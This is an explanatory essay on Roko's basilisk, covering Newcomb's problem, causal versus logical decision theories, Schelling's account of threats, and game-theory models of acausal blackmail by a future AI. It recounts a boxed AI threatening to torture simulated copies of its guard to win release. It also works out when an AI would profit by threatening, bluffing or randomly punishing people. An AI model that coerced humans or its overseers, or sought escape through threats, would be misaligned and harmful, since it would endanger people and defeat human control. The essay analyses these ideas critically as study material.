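# Roko's Basilisk and the fear of being left without a share in superintelligence

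## The decision problems behind the argument

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people who knew it might one day exist and did not do what they could to help create it. A user named Roko posted this punishment version of the argument in July 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. A more recent argument, the exclusion version, keeps the pressure to help but drops the punishment. It holds that anyone without a stake in advanced AI when it arrives, such as company shares or computing capacity, will be poor or powerless afterwards, so everyone has a reason to join the builders or buy in. People in San Francisco call this fear the "permanent underclass," a phrase that, according to City Journal's *The Permanent Underclass Is Already Here*, began as a kind of inside joke among people in the tech industry. Both arguments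 give a person a private reason to speed up a technology that the same person might prefer to see slowed down. Whether the likeness goes deeper is a question for decision theory and game theory, and most of the tools for answering it are older than LessWrong.

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. A singleton is a single agent, such as a superintelligence, that controls the world's most important decisions. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a goal that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, proposed for a superintelligence. Under CEV, the AI should do what humanity would want if humanity knew more and reasoned better. CEV is attractive because nobody has to write down the right values in advance.

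### Expected utility

Decision theorists usually score an act by its expected utility. They list the possible outcomes, multiply the value of each by its probability given the act, and add up the results. Suppose a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 100 to her, an evening of study is worth −10, and studying raises her chance of passing from 50% to 90%. Studying scores 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 and not studying scores 0.5 × 100 = 50, so she should study.

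The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses a student like this one to show the limits of dominance reasoning. An option "dominates" its rivals if it comes out ahead in every possible state of the world, and picking the dominant option is normally good advice. The student might think that studying wastes her evening whether she is going to pass or fail, so not studying dominates. This is a mistake because studying affects whether she passes. Everybody agrees about her case, but disagreement starts with cases where an act is correlated with a good state of the world and does nothing to cause it.

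### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in a 1969 paper. A predictor with an excellent record sets two boxes in front of you. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. The predictor has already forecast your choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that you would take that box alone. You know all of this, and your choice can't change what is in the boxes.

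| | Forecast: opaque box only | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy. He asked only that you have "enormous confidence" in it, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) uses 99%. Taking one box then has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. With these prizes, taking one box has the higher expected value whenever the accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

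People who accept this calculation follow evidential decision theory. They ask how likely they are to get the million *given that* they take one box, and they treat their own choice as evidence about what the predictor did.

Followers of causal decision theory count only what an act causes, so they reject that calculation. Let q be the probability that the million is already in the opaque box. Your choice cannot change q, so it is the same whether you take one box or both. Taking only the opaque box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both pays $1,000 more whatever q is. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, suggests imagining that the opaque box has no back, so a friend standing behind it can see inside but cannot signal to you. Whether your friend sees a million dollars or nothing, you would leave with $1,000 more by taking both.

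One-boxers reply that people who take one box go home with a million dollars and people who take both go home with a thousand, so two-boxing seems an odd choice to call rational. Causal theorists answer that the predictor has simply decided to reward irrationality, much as an eccentric might pay a million dollars to anyone who can believe that the sky is green. *Two-boxing is irrational* makes a different objection to taking both boxes. Once you have decided to take both, you expect to get a thousand dollars, so the only aim left for the decision is to get more than you *would have* got by taking one box. The paper argues that this is not an intelligible aim.

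Nozick remarked that people divide almost evenly over Newcomb's problem, and philosophers are still roughly split. In the 2020 poll reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 31% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards one box and 39% towards two. The 48 decision theorists polled were much less divided, with 73% favoring two boxes and 21% favoring one.

Both camps agree that you should bind yourself to taking only the opaque box if you can do so before the predictor makes the forecast. Binding yourself in advance to an act that you would later have no reason to perform is called precommitment. Even a strict causal theorist should precommit here, because the binding comes before the forecast and causes the million to be there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some causal theorists go further and allow that a rational person should cultivate a standing disposition to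 take one box, though they insist that the act itself remains irrational. The remaining dispute is therefore about the person who arrives with no such preparation.

### Logical decision theories

Yudkowsky did not adopt evidential decision theory, although it appears to offer a way to get the million, and he explains why with an invented medical study. In the study, 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of people who do not. A second study then finds a gene that makes people more likely both to enjoy gum and to get abscesses. Among carriers, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of abstainers; among everyone else, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum therefore protects people whether or not they have the gene. But it is also awful news, because it suggests that you are a carrier, and a person who chooses whichever act would be better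 news will give up gum and run a higher risk. Some evidential theorists reply with the "tickle defense," which lets them chew the gum. Its proponents believe that it also commits them to taking both of Newcomb's boxes.

Yudkowsky wanted a single rule under which a person chews the gum and leaves the transparent box alone. He proposed timeless decision theory, an early member of the family now called logical decision theories. The family also includes updateless decision theory, developed by the cryptographer Wei Dai, and functional decision theory. The Alignment Forum's entry *Newcomb's Problem* gives their shared principle: "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm."

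Two pocket calculators on different continents both show 5,481 when someone keys in 63 × 87. Neither display causes the other, but both depend on the same fact of arithmetic, and if that fact could somehow be different, both displays would be different. A logical decision theorist thinks of a choice in the same way. There is a fact about what your way of reasoning yields in Newcomb's problem. A good predictor works out that fact beforehand and fills the box accordingly, and your choice later follows from the same fact, so nothing has to travel backwards in time. Since the forecast matches your choice, you get the million if your reasoning yields "one box" and $1,000 if it yields "both." You should therefore be a reasoner who takes one box. In the gum case, the gene does not depend on what your reasoning yields, so you may as well chew.

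A logical decision theorist would take both boxes, like anyone else, if the predictor had filled the opaque box without regard to what they would choose.

### The prisoner's dilemma, alone and with a copy

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players who cannot communicate or make a binding agreement. Each either cooperates or defects. In one common version, each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the cooperator gets nothing.

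| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You $10, other $10 | You $0, other $15 |
| You defect | You $15, other $0 | You $1, other $1 |

Defection dominates because it gets you more money whatever the other player does: $15 instead of $10 if they cooperate, and $1 instead of nothing if they defect. The same is true for the other player, so two people who reason this way get $1 each when they could have had $10 each.

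If the other player is an exact copy of you, facing the same choice with the same information, the copy will do whatever you do. Neither of you can then exploit the other, and the only possible outcomes are $10 each or $1 each. Causal decision theorists still defect, because your choice has no influence on the copy in the other room, and whichever move the copy makes, you do better by defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the argument with "psychological twins" and adds that each twin in effect faces Newcomb's problem, with the other twin's move in the role of the box.

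A logical decision theorist cooperates. Both players run the same computation, so choosing its output determines both moves, and mutual cooperation pays $10 while mutual defection pays $1. The players do not have to be perfect copies. If their reasoning is similar enough that their moves match with probability p, cooperating is worth 10p and defecting is worth p + 15(1 − p), or 15 − 14p. Cooperating is therefore better when p is above 62.5%. This threshold is well above the 50.05% in Newcomb's problem because the temptation to defect is larger relative to the prize.

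This result holds only under strict conditions. The players' moves must match because of how they reason. Against a rock with the word "cooperate" painted on it, a logical decision theorist defects and takes the $15, since the rock will cooperate regardless. Against a thinking opponent, each side needs good grounds for believing that the other's move depends on its own, and an opponent who could fake those grounds and then defect would do better than by cooperating. So cooperation in Yudkowsky's theory depends on how much the players know about each other, not on generosity.

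### Threats and precommitment

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of threats in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He defines a threat as a declaration that you will respond to someone's conduct by doing something you would prefer not to do when the time came. Telling a trespasser that you will shoot is a threat, but telling him that you will call the police is only a warning, because you would want to call them anyway. Schelling also imagines threatening to blow up himself and a companion unless the companion closes the window. The companion has little reason to comply, because Schelling would not want to carry out the threat.

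Suppose a man demands $1,000 from a shopkeeper and threatens a nuisance lawsuit if she refuses. The suit would cost her $5,000 to fight, while it would cost him $400 and win him nothing. If she refuses, he can either sue and lose $400 or drop the matter and lose nothing. Suing can't undo her refusal, so he drops the matter. She can work this out from the start, so she refuses, and the threat fails even though carrying it out would hurt her far more than him.

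Suing could be rational if other people are watching and the threatener will deal with them later. In Schelling's example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private citizen because it has a reputation to protect in later accident claims. Without later dealings, suing after the threat has failed would leave the threatener with legal costs and no benefit.

Precommitment changes the man's incentives. Before he approaches the shopkeeper, he signs a contract to pay a third party $600 if she refuses and he does not sue. If she refuses, suing would cost him $400 and not suing would cost him $600, so he would sue. Once the shopkeeper has seen the contract, her choice is between paying $1,000 and losing $5,000, so she pays. He never has to sue or pay the penalty. He has gained by making one of his own options worse, which illustrates Schelling's paradox that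 the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself.

The contract works only if she knows about it. Otherwise it cannot frighten her, and he is left with a lawsuit he does not want. The contract also has to be hard to undo. Schelling describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000 for it. Above $16,000, the buyer would lose more on the bet than he could gain from the house, so the seller has to accept that price or lose the sale. But the seller could undo the commitment by finding the third party and paying for the buyer's release. A threat large enough to work never has to be carried out, so in theory no threat is too large. In practice, the victim may not believe a monstrous penalty for a small offense, in which case the threat fails to deter her.

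The victim can use precommitment too. The shopkeeper might put her money beyond her own reach, make herself impossible to contact, or become so well known for stubbornness that nobody bothers to threaten her. Schelling thought that genuine ignorance or disbelief might work best, because a threatener finds it more convincing than pretense. All of these defenses have to be in place before the other side commits itself, because once the man has signed his contract, he will sue her if she refuses to pay.

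In Schelling's cases, somebody has to sign a contract, stake a reputation or send a message. A threat might need none of these if one agent could predict another's reasoning as well as Newcomb's predictor does. This is the idea behind acausal blackmail, in which a threat works only because the victim predicts the threatener, with no message or causal influence between them.

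## What Roko argued in 2010

LessWrong users were discussing acausal blackmail before Roko took it up. According to *Roko's basilisk*, an article in the skeptics' encyclopedia RationalWiki, a user named Stuart Armstrong introduced the idea in a March 2010 post, as a consequence of the timeless decision theory that Yudkowsky had described at a workshop. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hosted the workshop. It was a nonprofit, funded by donations, that hoped to create a safe superintelligence. Roko was an intern there in July 2010, when people at the institute were already talking about something like the basilisk. On July 23 he posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick" on LessWrong. Yudkowsky deleted it within hours, but copies survived. The post offered donors a way out of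 a difficulty, and described the threat from a future AI as part of that difficulty.

### The altruist's burden

Roko had described the difficulty a day earlier, in *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*. He argued that people in a market do useful things because somebody pays them, but that charity has no comparable incentive. Someone who gives away most of their income helps billions of strangers by a tiny amount each, which the strangers don't notice, while the donor's partner, children and friends notice what they lose and have a reason to retaliate. Roko called this penalty the altruist's burden. Economists know the pattern from politics, where a small group with a lot at stake tends to beat a large group whose members each have little at stake.

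Roko thought that anyone who worked to reduce existential risk (a catastrophe that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) faced social pressure, partly because outsiders found the cause weird. His evidence was mostly personal. He said that somebody important in the movement was under pressure from a partner to do less, and that his own relations with his family had suffered. He also cited experiments in which romantic cues made men spend more on conspicuous luxuries and made women more helpful in public but not in private, though he granted that these supported his argument only a little. Commenters replied that partners resent time and money spent elsewhere, whether or not it goes to charity, and that altruists can look for friends who approve of giving.

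The Quantum Billionaire Trick relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of the universe. If a bet depends on a quantum event, some version of the gambler wins. A participant in the online discussion *Which random money schemes do you think would be best at this?* gave the example of letting a quantum random number generator choose when to bet 25 bitcoins at ten to one, which would leave the gambler with about 248 bitcoins "in one of 10 universes." Roko's scheme needed only a lottery ticket and a firm commitment to give any winnings to AI research. In some branch the buyer becomes enormously rich and pays for a great deal of research. In nearly all the others the buyer loses only the price of a ticket, so the partner has little reason to complain.

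The trick does not raise more money on average. A one-in-ten chance of ten times your stake is worth your stake, and lotteries pay out less than they take in. The trick concentrates the giving in one branch, while the rest give hardly anything. So the scheme appeals only to a donor who cares about the total across branches and thinks of the lottery winner as himself. *Roko's basilisk* says the scheme also involved acausal trade with AIs in other branches that do not share human values. In acausal trade, each side does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. Roko answered "sure" when a commenter asked whether he was actually doing all this.

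### The threat from a benevolent AI

Roko presented the threat as one more thing for donors to worry about. A future singleton, he wrote, "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and had not given all of their disposable income to the cause. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A benevolent singleton will one day exist.
2. It will want to have existed sooner.
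3. It will reason acausally, as the logical decision theories recommend.
4. People alive now can predict its reasoning well enough for a threat to reach them.
5. The threat would make those people give more.
6. The singleton may therefore have precommitted to punish everyone who knew about existential risk and gave less than all of their disposable income.

Roko had in mind an AI that pursues CEV, the kind that SIAI hoped to build. Such an AI would regret a delay because it is benevolent. More than 150,000 people die every day, so an AI that could have saved them would count each year of delay as a loss of about 55 million lives. If punishing a few thousand half-hearted donors had brought its arrival forward by even a week, an AI that cared only about total welfare might think the punishment worthwhile. Roko agreed that this would be unjust, but he called it "the kind of unjust thing that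 is oh-so-very utilitarian."

The Alignment Forum's entry on the basilisk explains the acausal part of the argument with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob but has read his program, which will do things she likes if she left him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she did not. If she is certain that Bob will exist one day, she has a reason to leave him the money. But if Bob follows causal decision theory, he would gain nothing by punishing her afterwards. Alice can see this in his program too, so she keeps her money.

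A Bob who follows a logical decision theory might go through with the punishment. Alice's accurate model of him is in effect a copy of his program, so his action must match her prediction, like the displays of the two calculators. If he decides to punish, she will have predicted it. The man with the nuisance lawsuit had to sign a contract and show it to the shopkeeper, but Bob can skip both steps because Alice already knows his program.

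The singleton would need a threat because a good future benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to bring it about. Suppose 1,000 activists could together raise the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 20%. Each would add an average of 0.01 percentage points, too little to motivate a purely self-interested activist. The threat of punishment would give each of them a personal reason to contribute.

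The argument also assumes that more money would bring the singleton sooner, and LessWrong users disagreed about that in the comments on Roko's earlier post. One wrote that money "isn't the limiting factor in making math breakthroughs happen." Another answered that anyone serious about creating a safe AI would want a full-time team, secure funding and a building to work in.

Roko presented the punishment as a possibility. He said the singleton "may" have precommitted to it, and he wrote part of his post for readers who put the probability at just 1%.

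### Who is at risk

A threat cannot influence people who have never heard of existential risk, so the singleton would have no reason to punish them. Roko imagined a future of "fun and plenty" for people ignoring the problem and "a living hell" for many of the people working on it, "say, the least generous half."

That last phrase does not quite fit the demand for 100% of disposable income. Nearly all donors would fail to meet a rule that demanded everything. The day before, Roko had written that he knew of nobody who gave even 99.5% to any charity. A rule against the least generous half would compare donors with one another, so half would always fall short, however much they gave.

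Giving more out of fear might not help either, because Roko thought the singleton would be even more likely to want to punish donors on whom the threat worked. He also thought it would target people who had considered the argument, because they would be better at simulating the singleton's reasoning. So a reader could become a target by following the post closely, and some commenters complained that this had just happened to them. One user compared the post to David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT," in which an image called a basilisk destroys the minds of people who see it. Another coined the name "Roko's basilisk" early in 2011.

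Roko proposed the lottery ticket as a way out for people who already knew about the singleton's threat. A donor who had committed all winnings to AI research would, in the branch where the ticket won, have paid what the singleton wanted. Roko thought this would settle the bargain in every other branch as well.

### A conclusion against building it

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI that pursues CEV and reasons acausally, because it might torture its own supporters. He did not conclude that people should help to build it. When one commenter objected that threats of torture would be more likely to bring SIAI a mob with pitchforks than donations, Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted SIAI to replace CEV with a goal that would not let an AI use threats against people who were trying to reduce existential risk.

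The singleton can punish people only if somebody builds it, so anyone who believes the threat could either pay or make sure that nobody does. A lone donor cannot count on stopping everyone else, and may decide to pay. SIAI, however, was still choosing what to build, and could decide whether to adopt the change of goal that Roko proposed.

Many retellings reverse this conclusion. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* first presents the argument as a reason to accept certain ideas about AI or to pay for its development, although it explains further down that Roko wanted to point out a possible flaw in CEV. Business Insider told readers they had "better help the robots make the world a better place." The Alignment Forum entry traces the confusion partly to RationalWiki, whose editors found Roko's reasoning hard to follow and took it for a promotion of Yudkowsky's program. RationalWiki was the main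 source on the affair for several years because the post had been deleted and the topic was banned on LessWrong.

### What else the retellings changed

The post was hard for outsiders to follow. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) identifies at least four premises that hardly anyone outside LessWrong would recognize, and writers for a general audience have simplified them in different ways.

Retellings most often change Roko's argument by replacing donating with building. Felton (2025), in *Roko's Basilisk*, quotes Roko's sentence about donors correctly, but then adds that the AI may punish anyone who knew about it and did not do what they could to bring it into existence. (He also attributes to Yudkowsky a remark about nightmares that Yudkowsky was quoting from Roko.) In the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley*, the programmer Gilfoyle decides to work on a new AI because he fears that "our digital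 overlords will punish those of us who did not help them."

West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) reproduces a passage from Tom Chivers's book *The AI Does Not Hate You* in which the basilisk spares people who "work to bring me about as fast as possible." Roko's version differs because his donors were supposed to pay for a lower risk of catastrophe, which in some circumstances could mean slowing AI down.

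Other writers leave out the AI's benevolence. According to The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, helping to create the AI guarantees that humans become obsolete, and refusing means that "the all-powerful AI might punish us for eternity." In a 2014 article for Slate, David Auerbach wrote of an "evil machine overlord." An evil AI might still want to exist sooner, but not to prevent harm, which was the reason Roko gave. An evil AI is also irrelevant to his complaint about CEV, since nobody at SIAI was proposing to build one.

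In popular accounts, the AI also punishes copies of people. Chivers's basilisk threatens to make a perfect copy of your mind and torture it for billions of subjective years, and Felton quotes the philosopher Isabel Millar on a simulation of you that suffers "for all eternity." Roko's own paragraph about punishment includes neither copies nor eternal suffering. It concerns "current existential risk reducers," who might live to meet the singleton in person. The popular version may still have some basis in the post, because *Roko's basilisk* credits the post with the idea that the AI might simulate people, first to predict what they would do and then to punish the simulation for it.

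According to the same article, Roko did not use the argument that you might already be the simulation. That argument goes back to a February 2010 post by Armstrong, in which an AI locked in a box threatens to torture vast numbers of copies of its guard unless the guard lets it out. The guard cannot be sure of not being a copy.

If the AI can punish copies of people, the threat extends to those who die before it exists. This version of the argument also requires you to care about what happens to your copy as you would if it happened to you.

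### Which premises the objections attack

Most of the later objections are aimed at a single step. Yudkowsky and RationalWiki's editors made most of those below, and the novelist Charles Stross made the point about indirect influence.

| Step in the argument | Objection |
|---|---|
| A benevolent singleton will exist | An AI with the opposite demands is just as easy to imagine, and any particular one is very improbable. |
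| It will want to have existed sooner | A benevolent AI would not torture people, even for the sake of an earlier start. |
| It will reason acausally | Punishing people for past choices costs resources and cannot change those choices. |
| People now can predict its reasoning | Nobody knows enough about a future superintelligence to model it in the detail required. |
| The threat would make people give more | People can refuse to respond to threats of this kind. Their influence on when the AI arrives may also be too indirect to matter. |
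| It may have precommitted to punish | The AI would do best if people believed the threat and it never spent anything on carrying it out. |
| Your copy's suffering is yours (added in retellings) | A copy is somebody else. |

Some of these objections work only against particular versions of the argument. The objection that a benevolent AI would not torture anyone doesn't apply if the AI is evil, as it is in some retellings, and doubts about copies would not reassure a donor who expects to be alive when the singleton arrives.

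## Whether a future AI could gain by threatening people today

Roko's singleton would have to influence people who made their decisions before it existed. Bob is in the same position with Alice, who has read his program. She can keep her money or send it to the people building him. If she keeps it, he can later punish her or leave her alone.

### A worked game

Suppose that if Alice pays Bob, he gains 100 and she loses 20, and that if he punishes her, he loses 10 and she loses 50. Bob makes a threat if his program will punish her for refusing to pay. If it won't, she has no reason to pay, and neither gains or loses anything. The figures are invented, but it matters only that Alice would rather pay than be punished and that Bob would rather not punish her.

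| | Bob's payoff | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bob threatens, Alice yields | 100 | −20 |
| Bob threatens, Alice refuses | −10 | −50 |
| Bob does not threaten | 0 | 0 |

Suppose first that Bob follows causal decision theory. Once Alice has refused, punishing her gets him −10 and sparing her gets him 0, so he spares her. She foresees this and keeps her money, and both end up with 0.

Suppose that Bob's program commits him to punishing anyone who refuses. An Alice who takes the program as given will pay, because −20 is better for her than −50, and Bob gets 100. If Alice instead refuses every threat, Bob loses 10. If he knew in advance which kind of Alice he faced, he would threaten only the first.

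Two pairs of policies are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own policy. In one, Bob threatens and Alice yields. In the other, Alice refuses all threats and Bob makes none, because he would lose 10 by making one. Alice loses nothing by her policy in that case, since Bob never threatens her. Bob prefers the first equilibrium and Alice prefers the second.

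Game theorists often discard an equilibrium if it relies on a move that the player would not want to make when the time came. *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) applies this test to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of some money and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. One of the game's equilibria fails because rejecting is never the second player's best reply. Alice's refusal and Bob's punishment both have the same weakness. If Bob's threat were real, Alice would lose 50 by refusing instead of 20 by giving in, and Bob would give up 10 for nothing by punishing her. Each side needs a commitment, and the result depends on whose commitment the other has to take as given.

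A real AI would have many potential targets and might be unable to tell them apart. If it commits to punishing everyone who refuses, it gains 100 from each person who yields and loses 10 on each person it punishes. When a fraction p of people yield, it gets 100p − 10(1 − p) per person on average, or 110p − 10. This is above zero if more than 1 person in 11 yields, so the AI could gain from the threat even if 90% of people ignored it.

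Alice is also in a weaker position when she is one of many targets. If Bob threatens only her, a known habit of refusing protects her. But when the AI threatens many people, it may threaten her because of what the others would do, and refusing then leaves her 30 worse off than yielding. Everyone would be better off if enough people refused, but someone who refuses while many others yield is punished and gains nothing.

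### Why punish anyone after the fact?

The most obvious objection is that the punishment would come too late to benefit the AI. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that a future agent that carried out the threat would be spending resources "at no gain to itself." Causal decision theory supports this objection, but Yudkowsky did not think it was enough, because he rejects that theory. If an AI can rationally cooperate with its copy in the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps it can also rationally carry out a punishment that people foresaw.

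Not every alternative to causal decision theory has this consequence. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before choosing. An evidential decision theorist who sees the million takes both boxes, as a causal one does, because her choice is no longer evidence about anything she doesn't know. A functional decision theorist leaves the thousand dollars behind, because if her way of reasoning led to taking both boxes, the predictor would have left the big box empty.

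Bob is in a similar position once he knows that Alice refused. If he followed causal or evidential decision theory, he would save his 10 by not punishing her. He would punish her only if he chose as functional decision theorists do, by asking which policy works out best given that others have predicted it.

Even then, Bob has a reason to punish only if the policy brings in money. If Alice refuses whatever his program contains, punishing her gets him −10 and sparing her gets him 0, so he spares her. If both sides predict each other perfectly, nobody is punished, because Bob collects from the people who yield and doesn't threaten the rest. Punishment happens only if he misjudges someone, or if he commits to punishing everyone in a crowd who refuses and enough people yield that he gains more from them than he loses by punishing the others. Roko's "living hell" for the least generous half of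 donors would need a crowd like that.

### Whether people could know about the commitment

Bob gets the 100 because Alice *believes* that he will punish her, so he would do best if she believed this but he never punished her. Yudkowsky compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, where a player does best by convincing the other to cooperate and then defecting. In the basilisk's case, defecting means not torturing anyone. If half of all people yield, an AI that punishes the other half averages 45 per person, while one that is expected to punish them but doesn't averages 50.

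This changes the 1-in-11 calculation, which assumed that nobody would yield to an AI that did not punish. People who are frightened by a thought experiment might yield either way. If 50% of them would yield to a punisher and more than 45% would also yield to a bluffer, the AI does better by bluffing. It has a reason to punish only if people can tell a punisher from a bluffer.

Alice can tell a real commitment from a fake one if she understands Bob's whole program. Any part she can't follow might contain an exception that cancels the punishment. Bob wants to appear committed whether or not he is, so she learns very little from how committed he appears. People today are much worse off than Alice because the AI's program doesn't exist yet. Someone who guesses now that a superintelligence will punish them would make the same guess whatever the AI later decided. An AI that recognized this would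 have no reason to use resources to carry out the punishment.

People who *could* read the program would be easier to exploit, and a threatener could use fewer resources by punishing at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) describes a game in which a different Alice decides whether to trust a robot that Bob has built. She can find out how likely it is to cooperate, but not what it will do on a given occasion. Bob could build a robot that always cooperates, but he does better with one that cooperates just over 83% of the time, the lowest rate at which Alice still benefits from trusting it. Learning this rate then gains her almost nothing, and in equilibrium she walks away.

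A blackmailer could reduce his losses in the same way. Alice yields if the chance of punishment is above 40%, because 40% of the 50 she would lose if punished equals the 20 she would lose by yielding. Bob can therefore commit to punishing only slightly more than 40% of those who refuse. His average loss per refusal falls from 10 to about 4, and threatening a crowd becomes worthwhile if about 1 person in 26 yields.

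Yudkowsky also doubts that people can model a superintelligence in enough detail for such a threat to work. He wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way, even if they were trying to arrange it, and that he could not see why anyone would try. He added that he knew of other obstacles but would not describe them, in case someone found a way around this one.

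In the worked game, Bob can gain by punishing even if Alice knows little about him. Suppose that she forecasts whether he is a punisher, pays only if she thinks he is, and is right with probability a in either case. If Bob punishes, he averages 110a − 10. If he doesn't, he gets money only when she is wrong, for an average of 100(1 − a). Punishing is better for him once a is above about 52%, which is barely better than guessing, so it is no defense to say that our forecasts are imperfect.

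Nobody has designed a superintelligence, so I think people's forecasts of how one would make decisions are guesses. This seems the best reason for an ordinary person to ignore the threat. It could stop applying if a company published the design of a powerful AI and people could test how it made decisions, because their forecasts might well then be right more than 52% of the time.

### Refusing to pay

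Alice may have good reason to ignore Bob's threat even if she understands him perfectly. In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky described an equilibrium in which "you engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail." He thought this was obviously right but admitted that he couldn't formally prove it without a better version of his theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares test the idea on a problem they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it got out. She writes a program that will publish the information unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running, so, like the contract in the nuisance lawsuit, it removes any doubt about whether she will follow through. She can predict perfectly whether a victim will pay, and she starts the program only if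 the victim will.

Causal and evidential decision theorists both pay when the blackmailer's letter arrives, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees that they will pay, so he sends them the letter. Before it arrived, either would have paid for a way to commit to refusing. A functional decision theorist would refuse even after receiving the letter, and the blackmailer never sends her one because he foresees this.

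The refusal does not depend on a perfect blackmailer. Suppose that she mistakenly starts the program against 0.09% of the people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000, so the functional decision theorist still refuses. The two policies break even at an error rate of 0.1%, and above that she pays. (The paper's example of a rate at which she pays, 0.011%, must be a misprint for 0.11%.)

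In Alice's game, refusing is the better policy as long as Bob mistakenly threatens fewer than 40% of refusers. This break-even rate is much higher than in the blackmailer's case because Bob's punishment is only two and a half times as bad as his demand, whereas the blackmailer's is a thousand times as bad. This is a problem for the view that functional decision theory defeats the basilisk. If the punishment is billions of years of torture, even a tiny chance of being threatened by mistake makes giving in the better policy, unless other considerations, such as rival threateners, cancel it out.

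Another of the paper's problems has "blackmail" in its name but contains no threat. A woman hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter in only two cases: the rumor is false and she would pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or the rumor is true and she wouldn't. An evidential decision theorist who gets the letter pays, because paying would mean that the rumor is false. If one house in a hundred has termites, a woman who would pay gets the letter and loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100. Her risk of termites is the same as if she were someone who would refuse.

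Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse to pay. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an earlier version of the problem, in which a researcher sends the letter to a stock-trading AI after reading its source code. Someone who donated to AI research because donating would be a reassuring sign about their own future would be making the same mistake as an evidential decision theorist who pays.

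Yudkowsky and Soares expect readers to resist the idea that someone who has actually received a blackmail letter should refuse to pay. Causal theorists reason as they do about Newcomb's problem. They say it would have been wise to commit last week to refusing, but the only sensible thing to do today is pay. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the functional decision theory paper for a journal, which rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he says he thinks the account is wrong and badly suited to persuading academic philosophers.

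Yudkowsky has also proposed a policy that gives in some of the time. If the other player in an ultimatum game demands $6 out of $10, when a fair share would be $5, Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The greedy player then averages slightly less than $5 and would have done better to ask for the fair share. If the demand is $9, the probability drops to slightly below 5/9. Someone who rejected every unfair demand would get nothing from greedy players, whereas Yudkowsky gets $4 about five times out of six when the demand is $6. The other player can't do better by committing to the demand earlier, since the probability depends only on its size.

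The policy helps Alice only a little. If the fair result for Bob is the 0 he would get without a threat, she can yield with a probability slightly below 1 in 11, the point at which he breaks even. Her average loss once he has threatened her is then about 47, compared with 50 if she always refuses. Yielding often is safe only when the threatener loses a lot from a failed threat, and Bob loses little by punishing her compared with what he hopes to gain.

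### Telling a threat from an offer

A policy of accepting trades and refusing threats is useful only if Alice can tell them apart. Schelling defines a threat as a response that the threatener would prefer not to carry out when the time comes. Blackmail fits this definition, because the blackmailer gets nothing from publishing an embarrassing photograph. A landlord who says he will evict a tenant for not paying rent isn't making a threat in this sense, because he can let the apartment to someone else and would evict her even if the prospect of eviction had never made anyone pay. If she ignores him on the principle that she doesn't give in to threats, she will lose her home.

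So Alice can ask whether Bob would do the same thing if he had no hope of influencing her. Swerving to avoid a boulder doesn't encourage more boulders. But if drivers always swerve for immovable obstacles, people who want the road to themselves have a reason to make themselves immovable too. To discourage this, a driver has to know how the obstacle got there, and she may not be able to find out.

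The definition also covers some conduct most people would defend. A shopkeeper who prosecutes every thief, even when the case costs her more than the stolen goods were worth, is making a threat in Schelling's sense. A thief who refused to give in to threats would go on stealing. We need a view about who has a right to what before we can say that the thief should give in and the blackmailer's victim should not. Decision theory doesn't supply one, because it works the same way for any set of goals.

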